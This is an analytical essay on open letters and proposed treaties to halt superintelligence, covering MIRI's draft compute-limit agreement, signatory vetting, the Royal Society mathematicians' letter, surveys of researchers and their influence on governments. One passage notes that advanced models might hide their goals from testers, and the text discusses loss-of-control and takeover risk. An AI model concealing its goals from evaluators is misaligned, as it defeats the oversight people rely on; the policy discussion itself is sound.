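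A much longer list of evidence appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a November 2025 paper by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues). They presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The paper suggests that governments might lift a ban once researchers have spent years solving AI alignment problems (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to do the development.

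Researchers are a long way from being able to show that superintelligence is safe. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice, or how it would act in situations unlike those in its training.

FLI's statement doesn't name anyone to judge whether a consensus exists. Tegmark wants independent experts with no financial stake to do it. Respondents to FLI's poll most often chose international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. One candidate is the UN-backed Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that the panel warned in September 2026 that current safeguards were "unravelling". A panel whose verdict could end a worldwide ban would come under far more pressure than one that only writes reports, and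 governments would fight over who sat on it.

The experts also start from very different views of the risk. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. In the debate, Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% without regulation, whereas Ball put the chance of AI taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01%. A panel could probably call a consensus "broad" despite a few objections, but not if more than a third of its experts saw a serious risk of catastrophe.

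Ball argued that researchers could not show that superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it and testing them under tight restrictions. If the law allowed only one approved group to do this, that group would have a monopoly, perhaps a global one, which he also considered dangerous.

Tegmark answered that engineers calculate the risk of a meltdown before they build a reactor. They can do this because they understand the physics and have tested the components, but nobody has a comparable theory of how a neural network's behaviour changes as it becomes more capable. Experiments on weaker models are of limited help, because some failures may not appear until a model is capable enough to hide its goals from its testers.

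The statement asks for agreement that development "will be done" safely, so scientists could approve a plan before the finished system exists. Such a plan might let developers build a slightly stronger model only if existing methods had correctly predicted how the last one would behave. This wouldn't remove the risk, since a dangerous change could still occur between one model and the next. It also wouldn't address Ball's worry about monopoly. Indeed, Scher and colleagues list a single monitored project among the conditions for ending their ban.

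### A draft agreement to enforce the ban

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to show what the 2025 statement could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its executive council. Other countries would join because of the danger, in return for benefits such as access to AI infrastructure, or under threat of sanctions.

The limits depend on how many floating-point operations a developer uses to train a model:

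- **Up to 10²² operations**, anyone could train a model without permission.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴**, the developer would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
- **Above 10²⁴**, training would be illegal.

The upper limit is the same as the one proposed for MAGIC in 2023, and a model built within it would fall far short of what anyone would call superintelligence. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about four times the limit for its R1 model, released in January 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing would produce a dangerous system. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

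To enforce the limits, governments would find and register the world's AI chips, using sales records, electricity consumption, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Running at half their maximum speed, 16 of these chips would take about a week to reach the level where monitoring starts, but about two years to reach the illegal level. Someone could therefore use a hidden cluster of this size to break the rules on approval, but training a powerful model on it would be slow.

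The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues admit is normally a bad idea. They estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a training run too small to need approval could produce a model as able as one at the upper limit in a little over four years, or in about two and a half years at the faster rate that Chan and colleagues cite. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

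They think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved training methods, which could hinder safety research. Someone who invented a way to train models that are easier to understand would need permission to try it at a useful scale, and the same invention might also make models more capable. Ball's worry about existing research is justified here, although researchers could still study the models that already exist.

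The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues think a five-year halt could substantially reduce the danger but might not be long enough to solve alignment, let alone problems such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. They also estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. FLI proposed a pause of that length in 2023 and said other countries wouldn't have time to catch up. A short pause by American companies would now lose them most of their lead.

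Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that people would miss out on useful AI, that inspections might leak secrets, and that governments could misuse the power to track chips and researchers. They respond that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up in control of a superintelligence. This argument is serious, but it compares the treaty with the worst case. A government could abuse its new powers even if nobody had been close to building superintelligence.

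Delay may be a bigger problem for the draft. In 2025 Scher and colleagues believed it would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They designed it to stop progress before AI could automate AI research, because after that point governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. AI has since taken over a substantial share of Anthropic's research. An agreement signed now would probably need the more intrusive inspections that Scher and colleagues tried to avoid.

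### Requests in autumn 2026

FLI's leaders have since focused on this kind of research. On 24 September 2026 Aguirre, FLI's president, called on every country to halt the development of recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. He also asked that companies be required to get one licence before developing a system and another before releasing it, which is close to what Tegmark proposed in the debate.

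Four days later, in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, FLI's policy director Brakel (2026) repeated a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit the practice until researchers have made it safe. The proposal still makes development wait for research, but companies already do what it would limit, so scientists can study it without first building a superintelligence. The limit would be harder to enforce than one on large training runs, because automated research is difficult to recognise from outside.

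Halting development is also politically difficult. Members of the US Congress have introduced bills to ban superintelligence, but Aguirre noted that President Trump had just rejected any international scheme to govern AI, and the draft agreement can't work without the United States. Brakel wants governments to invest now in hardware that could verify a later deal between the United States and China.

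## Who signs, and what a signature shows

FLI's leaders can call for a halt on their own, but they get more attention when Nobel laureates and AI pioneers join them. Organisers therefore put a lot of work into the list of signatories, and how they compile it affects what readers can learn from it.

### How organisers collect signatures

Organizers do much of their recruiting before they publish a letter, and famous names on the first day give journalists a story. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a study of the pause letter's early signatories, reports that FLI personally recruited hundreds of leading researchers and people in the industry in the weeks before publication.

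Organisers then usually open the list to others. When mathematicians wrote to the Royal Society in September 2026, members of the Society signed the letter itself, and other mathematicians could support it through a second document, *Mathematicians concerned about the pace of development of AI* (2026). Readers can therefore count the Society's members without searching through hundreds of other names. Anyone could sign FLI's 2025 statement, so its total doesn't show how many experts agree.

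Organisers often draw attention to the prizewinners on a long list of signatories. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) mentions Nobel laureates, Turing Award winners and Fields medallists among the more than 1,000 signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement. Hiscott and Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, led the statement, which was about the risks Anthropic was taking and appeared the day before the company went public in November 2026. The Turing Award is for computer science and the Fields Medal for mathematics, while a Nobel laureate may have spent a career on proteins, so these signatories, though all brilliant, differ in how much they know about AI.

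Checking identities became a problem with the pause letter because, at first, anyone could type in a name. In *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess* (*Vice*), Xiang (2023) reported that the list had included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Yann LeCun, neither of whom had signed. LeCun's name looked plausible because he had signed FLI's 2015 letter, but he said he disagreed with the premise of the pause letter.

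The Future of Life Institute (FLI) now says that everyone who signs must confirm an email address, that filters remove spam and duplicates, and that a staff member reviews each entry before it is published. FLI marks a signature as "verified" only if its staff have been in direct contact with the person or the person has publicly announced that they signed. Someone could pass the email check by opening an account in another person's name, but a reviewer would probably notice an entry in the name of a head of state.

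Vetting may also explain why signature counts for the pause letter differ so much. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in spring 2023 that over 50,000 people had signed in less than two months, far more than FLI's published total then or now. The most likely reason is that FLI rejected many of the entries or never finished checking them.

The website of the Leiden Declaration, a statement about AI in mathematics, labels many names to show that the person confirmed an email address or has an ORCID, an identification number that researchers use to keep track of their publications. Some names have no label, and the list includes a school teacher and a school student. An ORCID connects a signature to a researcher's record, but it doesn't show that the researcher read the text carefully.

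Almost a quarter of the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, the letter from AI company employees, withheld their names. An employee may have good reasons to sign anonymously, such as a nervous manager or a job application at another company. But readers then have to trust the organisers that the anonymous signatories exist and work where they say they do. Readers also can't find out how senior these people are or how long they have worked there. Anonymous signatures are useful for estimating how widespread a worry is inside a company, but they add little expert authority.

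### What early signatories of the pause letter thought

Even a real name on a strongly worded letter is weaker evidence of agreement than most readers would assume. To find out why experts had signed the pause letter, Struckman and Kupiec, then at MIT, emailed the first hundred signatories with publicly available addresses and nearly all the early signatories connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and got 37 responses (26%). They interviewed 21 of the respondents, and the others filled in a short online form. The interviewees lived on five continents and included computer scientists, law professors and chief executives.

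Almost none of them had signed with much hope that companies would stop for six months, and some thought a pause was the wrong request. Most didn't expect the kind of apocalypse that parts of the letter warned about. Few said they had signed because they agreed with most of the text. Moshe Vardi, who had won an FLI grant in 2015, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

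They signed to draw attention to their concerns. All of them thought AI companies were moving too fast. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, believed the letter would give companies "some cover" for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a robotics researcher, hoped to reach regulators and didn't think a thousand signatures alone would make a difference. Others wanted to warn the public. Their worries included misinformation, job losses, emotional attachment to chatbots, the concentration of power and environmental damage.

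Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, said that nobody agrees with everything in such a document, so "you weigh it up", and that on average the letter was close to what he believed. That is a reasonable way to decide whether to sign, but it means a reader can't assume that every signatory supports a particular sentence, such as the request for a six-month pause.

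Struckman and Kupiec wrote this small study for a university course, without peer review, and they admit that the sample is biased. People with reservations may have been keener to reply because they wanted to explain themselves. The interviewees also approved how the paper represented them, which protects against misquotation but gave them a chance to tone down anything embarrassing. So the study can't show what share of all the signatories had doubts, but it does show that several well-qualified people signed a letter they largely disagreed with.

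The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement has 22 words. The center's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* explains that the statement is short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Nobody can sign it while rejecting most of what it says, so a signature on it is better evidence that someone takes extinction seriously than a signature on a longer letter.

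### Inside knowledge and independence

People who sign letters about advanced AI usually have one of two claims to authority, and it is hard to have both. Some work at AI companies and know things that outsiders don't. Others have no connection to the companies, so nobody can accuse them of promoting a product.

The employees behind *Pacing the Frontier* use models before the public hears about them and can see how much of their colleagues' work AI agents now do. When they say that automated AI research may be close, they are drawing on what they see at work. Many also own shares in their employers, and investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it went public. A slowdown could make those shares less valuable, which is a reason to believe an employee who asks for one. But a warning that a product may soon be extremely powerful is also good advertising for it.

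An employee can make a warning more convincing by making a personal sacrifice. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because he was worried that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days, and that the heads of frontier AI companies added to it by calling for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but he could still be wrong. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic risked much less by signing *Pacing the Frontier*, since both companies endorsed the letter.

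When chief executives say their own technology is dangerous, many people suspect a sales pitch or an attempt to protect their business. That suspicion gave people outside the industry a reason to speak up, and the mathematicians of the Royal Society did so a week after Coxon's announcement.

### The letter to the Royal Society

Forty-two mathematicians wrote to Paul Nurse, the president of the Royal Society, on 16 September 2026. All were Fellows or Foreign Members, whom the Society elects for their scientific achievements. The Oxford mathematician Ben Green announced the letter in a guest post on the blog of Terence Tao, a Fields medallist. In *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, Green (2026) wrote that people often respond to warnings about AI by asking whether they have heard it all before, or whether the AI companies are just creating hype. He argued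 that mathematicians could see for themselves, perhaps better than other scientists, that the speed of development was very worrying.

The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* opens with its signatories' "extreme concern about the pace of development of AI" and its implications for humanity and civilisation. Its second sentence is "None of us have any significant involvement with AI companies," so anyone with such involvement couldn't sign. This excluded Tao, a Corresponding Fellow of the Society who has worked with the AI industry on several projects. He explained this in a note above Green's post and added that he supported the letter.

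The signatories then wrote that, in their own subject, they had seen the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic go in three months "from around the level of a strong student" to solving several open research questions. They mentioned a result by an OpenAI model on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for the flow of liquids and gases. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each in 2000.

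*Математики говорять про надзвичайну загрозу від ШІ* (Kovalenko, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of Times Higher Education's coverage, sets out the rest of the argument. The signatories thought the models had reached the level of leading mathematicians in many areas and could well surpass people fairly soon. They argued that if AI could improve this quickly in mathematics, people should take seriously the possibility of similar progress in hacking, autonomous weapons, the design of biological and chemical agents, and disinformation. They also pointed out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk had given similar warnings.

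The signatories asked the Society to state publicly that the situation was an emergency, and to use its authority to get this across to the government and the media. They didn't propose a moratorium or a plan for regulating AI. The request was easy to grant because it would have committed nobody to spending money or passing a law. But an academy that declares an emergency can expect ministers to ask what they should do, and the letter didn't suggest anything Nurse could tell them.

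About 500 mathematicians had added their support to the original 42 by November. The Society's most visible response was a conference, "Mathematics in the age of AI", held at its London headquarters on 29 October, with about 300 people in a crowded lecture hall and at least 700 online. Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*, questioned whether this was the response the signatories had in mind. But Green organised the conference with Jonathan Keating, another Oxford mathematician, so at least one of the letter's main promoters wanted it. Green opened it by saying mathematics could have a golden age, though "much of what we value is under threat" (Plus Maths, *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?*, 2026).

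The meeting mainly discussed the threat to mathematics. On 16 November the Society published a summary, and the computer scientist Richard DeMillo reprinted its description of the meeting in *The Royal Society recognizes the knowledge production problem* (2026), on his blog Number 10. The topics were AI in mathematical discovery, checking proofs, the importance of human understanding, publishing, recognition for researchers, research culture and the prospects of young mathematicians. These are serious matters for the profession, but a government official would not learn from this list that 42 members of the academy fear for civilisation.

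### Whether mathematicians are experts on this risk

The letter makes a claim about mathematics and a claim about danger, and its signatories are much better qualified to make the first. A number theorist can read a proof by an AI system and judge whether it is correct, how original it is and how long a good colleague would have needed to find it, so nobody has to take a company's word for any of this. The 42 signatories are about as expert as anyone in the world on the speed of progress in mathematics, and their independence makes their evidence more valuable.

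Their argument is weaker when they generalise from mathematics to other fields. Mathematics may be unusually easy for AI because a computer can check a formal proof, so developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it whenever it succeeds. Training a model to design a virus requires laboratory experiments, which are slow and expensive. Hacking is closer to mathematics, since an attack on a test system either works or fails, and the Hugging Face breach suggests that progress there has also been fast. The comparison with mathematics is therefore fairly good for cyberattacks but much less certain for biological weapons.

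Whether very capable AI would threaten human survival depends on what goals such systems would have, whether people could notice and correct harmful ones, and how governments and companies would behave. A career in geometry doesn't provide special knowledge of any of these. Luckhurst describes the letter as coming after AI executives warned of a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years. So the signatories' view of extinction risk relied partly on AI executives, whose influence they had tried to keep out.

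Mathematical ability is no substitute for having studied AI risk, as the experience of Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician and Fields medallist, shows. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026), he explains that he joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be, not because he is an expert. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, which its host never released. Gowers's main argument then was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear it would have any. He now thinks most of his arguments were "layer-1" ones, meaning objections that occur to people when they first consider a subject and to which specialists already have replies.

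Mathematicians may still have something to contribute. The new institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, received a Fields Medal in summer 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. He accepts that an international treaty to slow down development would probably help far more than better theory, especially in the short term, but he thinks everyone who can help should. Gowers supports this view by calculating that if mathematicians reduced the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million of the world's eight billion-plus people on average. The arithmetic is right, but nobody knows whether mathematicians can make that much difference, and the same calculation would justify almost any project with a small chance of preventing extinction.

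The Royal Society could reasonably have given the letter a lot of weight on how fast AI is improving, and much less on how dangerous it is. To assess the danger, it could have brought the mathematicians together with computer scientists, security experts and biologists.

Signatories who are independent of AI companies can still have something at stake. AI threatens to take over the work that mathematicians love and that universities pay them to do. Gowers leads a research group in Cambridge that tries to get computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it. He says large language models have removed one of the main reasons for the group's work, because they can now prove theorems without insights into how people do it. People in this position may notice how fast AI is advancing before anyone else does, but they may find it hard to distinguish a threat to their profession from a threat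 to humanity.

### Why people decline to sign

Five days before the letter to Nurse, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The "misalignment" is between the technology industry and mathematics. The medallists wrote about the future of mathematics, not about extinction, though news reports about alarmed mathematicians can make the two texts sound alike. Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that the declaration came a week after AI had overcome one of the subject's biggest open problems.

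The medallists argued that solving problems is only a tool, and a stand-in for the real goal of "conceptual understanding and insight". AI companies use famous problems to test their models, and a correct proof passes the test whether or not anyone learns from it. The medallists warned that if AI systems mass-produce true and false statements ever faster, they could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop.

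Gowers sympathised with much of this. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He began by writing down the differences between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 and 6. He noticed that when he started with *n*th powers, he always ended up repeating the number *n*!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*, which for cubes is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6. He didn't prove the theorem, but when his teachers later reached this topic he understood it much better. If a machine had just given him a proof, he would have missed this.

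Even so, Gowers couldn't sign. The medallists had written that understanding is the primary goal, but he thinks mathematicians differ on this. Some try to understand a subject because it helps them solve problems, while others solve problems because it helps them understand. He considers it healthy for a field to have both, and worried that the declaration would imply that a large fraction of mathematicians, himself included, had the wrong temperament. He also feared that the community might become bitterly divided, and insisted that he wasn't joining an opposing camp.

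His post shows that signatures are an unreliable guide to who agrees with a letter. Gowers agreed with much of the medallists' declaration but didn't sign it, because he wanted the central argument to be one he could defend. Vardi signed the pause letter despite disagreeing with almost every line, since its signatories were content if it pushed in the right direction.

A missing name is even harder to interpret than a signature. Tsimerman didn't sign the medallists' declaration, though he was so worried about extinction that he had changed careers. Tao's name is missing from the letter to Nurse only because the rule on company ties excluded him. Others may never have been invited to sign, or may dislike open letters in general.

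Gowers disclosed his links to the industry. He has contacts in OpenAI's mathematics group, gets early access to some models, usually a few days before their release, and doesn't pay for the most expensive versions. OpenAI has never paid him. It isn't clear whether these links would count as "significant involvement" under the rule in the letter to Nurse. A strict rule makes a letter look more independent but excludes people who have used the newest systems most. Organisers could reduce this problem by letting such people sign and printing their company ties next to their names.

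### Why a survey is better for measuring opinion

A count of signatures doesn't show what share of the people who saw a letter chose to sign it. If 1,000 researchers sign, readers don't know whether 1,100 or 100,000 saw the letter. People who run a survey, by contrast, know how many they asked.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of AI researchers, the largest of its kind at the time. The survey team wrote to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15%. Katja Grace had started AI Impacts, the project that ran the survey, and it received one of FLI's 2015 grants.

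| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power | Median 5% |
| Probability that this happens because people can't control advanced AI | Median 10% |
| Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | 2047 |
| Should AI safety research have a higher priority? | About 70% said it should |
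| Would faster or slower progress be better for humanity? | About 35% said slower, 27% the current speed and 38% faster |

The two answers on extinction are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means. Different groups of respondents answered the two questions, and the more specific wording probably made the danger easier to imagine. The figures show that many researchers don't dismiss the risk, but the answers depend too much on wording for the difference between 5% and 10% to be reliable.

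Scher and colleagues cited this survey for the finding that 38% of researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. That share is more than 1,000 respondents. If an organiser had persuaded all of them to sign a letter warning of catastrophe, journalists could truthfully have reported that over 1,000 published AI researchers saw a serious risk. A rival organiser could have collected a longer list from the other 1,700 or so for a letter saying that the risk was below 10%. Both lists would be genuine, but neither would show how researchers as a whole were divided.

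The survey has a selection problem too, because about 85% of the people it approached didn't answer. The true share who see a risk of 10% or more could be anywhere from about 6% (38% of 15%), if none of the non-respondents do, to about 91%, if all of them do. The real figure is almost certainly far from both extremes, but researchers who already worry about AI may be keener to answer questions about its future. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this bias by revealing little about the topic in their invitation and offering a reward for taking part. For an open letter, nobody can calculate such limits unless the organisers publish how many people they asked.

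On policy, the survey supports some letters better than others. Most respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority, which is close to what the 2015 signatories had recommended. But half a year after FLI published the pause letter, respondents were almost evenly split on whether they preferred slower or faster progress. Someone who saw only the letter's tens of thousands of signatures might have thought the field wanted to slow down.

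The survey answers are now three years old. In 2023 no AI system was solving leading open problems in mathematics or doing a quarter of a company's research, and researchers might give quite different dates and probabilities today. Letters can be more current, because organisers can gather names within days of an event like the Hugging Face breach, while a careful survey takes months.

Readers can sometimes work out what share of a group signed a letter. Fewer than 70 people have won the Fields Medal, and between 40 and 50 of them are alive. The 25 signatories of the September declaration are about half of all living medallists, an unusually large share for an open letter. This is much stronger evidence of what leading mathematicians think than several thousand signatures from an unknown number of readers would be, even though Gowers, a medallist who shared many of the signatories' concerns,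 did not sign.

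## How letters reach governments, and what can be credited to them

Ministers may never read an open letter, even if half of all living Fields medallists sign it. When a letter does reach a government, its effect is hard to separate from other influences. Ministers also hear from companies, intelligence agencies, voters and their own scientists, and most letters about AI have come out when all of these groups were already talking about AI. Organisers are still tempted to credit their letter with whatever the government does next.

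### The routes into government

Open letters usually reach governments through press coverage. Reporters write about the famous names on a letter and then ask ministers for a response. Within two days of the extinction statement of 30 May 2023, Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said publicly that his government was looking at the matter carefully.

A signatory may also testify before lawmakers. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and well-known critic of the AI industry, signed the pause letter in March 2023 and appeared alongside Sam Altman at a US Senate hearing eight weeks later. Lawmakers at a hearing can ask about matters the letter left out, and the answers go into the official record.

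Advisers can bring an argument into government without publicity. In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth wrote an essay in the *Financial Times* urging people to slow the race to "God-like AI". Two months later the British government chose him to chair the taskforce that became the AI Security Institute (AISI). Worried researchers could then reach the government through someone who shared many of their concerns.

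Politicians sometimes quote a letter in a speech or borrow from it in a bill. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read out the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Letters can also help summit hosts, who need an agenda that many countries can accept. A letter with signatories from both China and the United States suggests that such an agenda exists.

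### How to recognise influence

Four kinds of evidence would support the claim that a letter influenced a decision:

1. The letter came out before officials began preparing the decision.
2. Officials named the letter when they explained what they were doing.
3. They adopted something the signatories had asked for, preferably something unusual.
4. No other cause would have been enough to produce the same decision.

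Whether a politician publicly mentions a letter can be a misleading guide to its influence. A prime minister may quote a letter to support a plan that was finished months earlier, or avoid mentioning a persuasive letter because its organisers are controversial. A policy that matches a letter's request is better evidence if the request is distinctive. If a government had imposed a moratorium of exactly six months in the summer of 2023, its length would have suggested that the pause letter had influenced it. A general promise to make AI safe would have been weaker evidence because it could have had many other sources.

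The hardest part of crediting a policy to a letter is ruling out other causes, because the same event often prompts both. After the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, scientists wrote letters and governments made plans. A letter that came out between the breach and a plan would look influential even if no official had read it. Many organisers also lobby politicians in private, so a bill can contain a letter's main request even if its sponsor never saw the letter.

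A claim of influence is *shown* if officials credited the letter or copied something distinctive from it, and no other cause explains the result as well. It is *plausible* if the timing fits and officials did something fairly specific that the signatories wanted, but could easily have done it for other reasons. Otherwise it is *unsupported*, though it may still be true. Claims about the same letter can get different grades, because it is much easier to change a speech than a law.

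### Einstein's letter to Roosevelt

People who hope to influence governments with letters often think of the one that Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt, dated 2 August 1939. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. He drafted the letter with help from other physicists, and Einstein, whose name Roosevelt would recognise, signed it.

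Einstein and Szilard warned that a chain reaction in uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. They suggested that Roosevelt choose a trusted person to keep in touch with the physicists, look for a supply of uranium ore, and help speed up experiments, partly by finding private donors.

They gave the letter to Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt. War broke out in Europe before Sachs met the president on 11 October. At the meeting, Sachs read out his own summary instead of the letter, and Roosevelt decided the matter needed action. Ten days later, an Advisory Committee on Uranium held its first meeting under Lyman Briggs, head of the National Bureau of Standards. The committee provided $6,000 for experiments, mainly to buy graphite for physicists at Columbia University.

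Roosevelt's reply to Einstein on 19 October shows that the letter influenced this first step. He wrote that the information had led him to set up a board to investigate. The committee also did roughly what Einstein and Szilard had wanted their trusted person to do, and nobody else was pressing the president about uranium.

Einstein's letters do not deserve credit for the Manhattan Project as well. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of the war, more than 300,000 times the first grant. Briggs's committee worked slowly, and two further letters from Einstein in the spring of 1940 did little to hurry it.

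The decisive evidence came from Britain. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most easily. Their estimate was too low, but it made it seem possible to build a bomb small enough for an aeroplane. The British government set up a secret group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to check the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that about 25 pounds would be enough, and that the material for a first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943.

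Briggs received the British findings and locked them in his safe. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist who had worked with the committee, discovered this when he flew to the United States that August, and began telling American physicists about them himself. On 9 October 1941, almost exactly two years after Sachs's visit, Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime research, presented the British conclusions to the president. Roosevelt approved a much larger effort, and the Army took it over the following year.

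A letter with a famous signature was enough to get the government to look into the question, but the government paid for a bomb only after a report with quantities and dates, and a war. The earlier committee plausibly gave American scientists a useful start, but the British reports might well have had the same effect without it.

Einstein's letter was also private, and Sachs had access to Roosevelt. Szilard was less successful in July 1945, when he and 69 other scientists on the project signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first giving the country a chance to surrender. They sent it through official channels, and the Army held it back. President Truman had not seen it when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

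### The Senate hearings and Bletchley

Altman and Marcus testified to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May 2023. The extinction statement came out two weeks later, so it can't have led to the hearing. The pause letter could have, but the claim that it did is unsupported. ChatGPT had reached an enormous audience by then, and senators had plenty of reasons to question the head of the company that made it.

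The pause letter influenced discussion in the Senate subcommittee, where a senator put its distinctive request to Altman, asking whether he would stop development for six months or longer. Altman replied that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months. Congress didn't adopt the request. In July the subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had both signed the letter, but as leading AI researchers they were obvious witnesses in any case.

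The pause letter had a clearer effect in Brussels. On 17 April 2023, 12 members of the European Parliament who were working on the EU's AI Act responded with their own open letter. They disagreed with some of the pause letter's more alarming statements but shared its main concern. They called on Commission President von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a world summit on AI, but that summit never took place.

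Sunak announced a different summit on 7 June. It was held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. They also supported an international report on the science, led by Bengio.

The two letters plausibly made Sunak more willing to hold a summit, but he could easily have decided to hold one without them. He announced the summit eight days after the extinction statement. But on 24 May, before the statement came out, he had met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office's account of the meeting already listed "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. A few days before that meeting, G7 leaders had also agreed to work together on AI.

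The statement influenced how Rishi Sunak explained the summit. In a speech at the Royal Society on 26 October, he quoted the whole sentence and attributed it to hundreds of leading AI experts. This gave a Conservative prime minister a respectable way to talk about human extinction. But he also said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, whereas the signatories of the pause letter had asked for new regulators. The countries at Bletchley discussed the danger described in both letters but ignored the remedy proposed in the pause letter.

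### British lawmakers and the Manchester Compact

In Britain in 2026, the signatories of one letter were themselves lawmakers. On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban developing, deploying and operating artificial superintelligence. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short speech in favour of a new law. Such bills draw attention to a subject but rarely become law.

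Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians signed the letter, which the campaign group ControlAI published.

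The signatories also asked Burnham to use Britain's upcoming presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027 to pursue an international agreement and build "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that Sobel's bill was not the right approach.

Eleven weeks later Burnham did promise to use the G20 presidency for AI safety. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, which consists mainly of the chairs of the House of Commons' other committees, that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the agreement he wants, the Manchester Compact, which has four guardrails:

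- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong, and can step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and criminals and other "bad actors" can't get hold of it.

The compact doesn't ban anything. Under the first guardrail, a company could build a superintelligence as long as people stayed in control of it. The lawmakers' letter therefore hasn't visibly moved British policy towards a ban.

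The letter could plausibly have influenced the plan for the G20. It came first, and its request that Burnham use the presidency to seek an agreement on advanced AI was fairly specific. But a country that leads the G20 has to choose priorities, and AI was an obvious one in the autumn of 2026. The compact's central principle, that people must always keep control of AI, is also much closer to a declaration adopted on 21 September than to the letter. In that declaration, 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, said that AI must stay under human control, as Aguirre noted that week.

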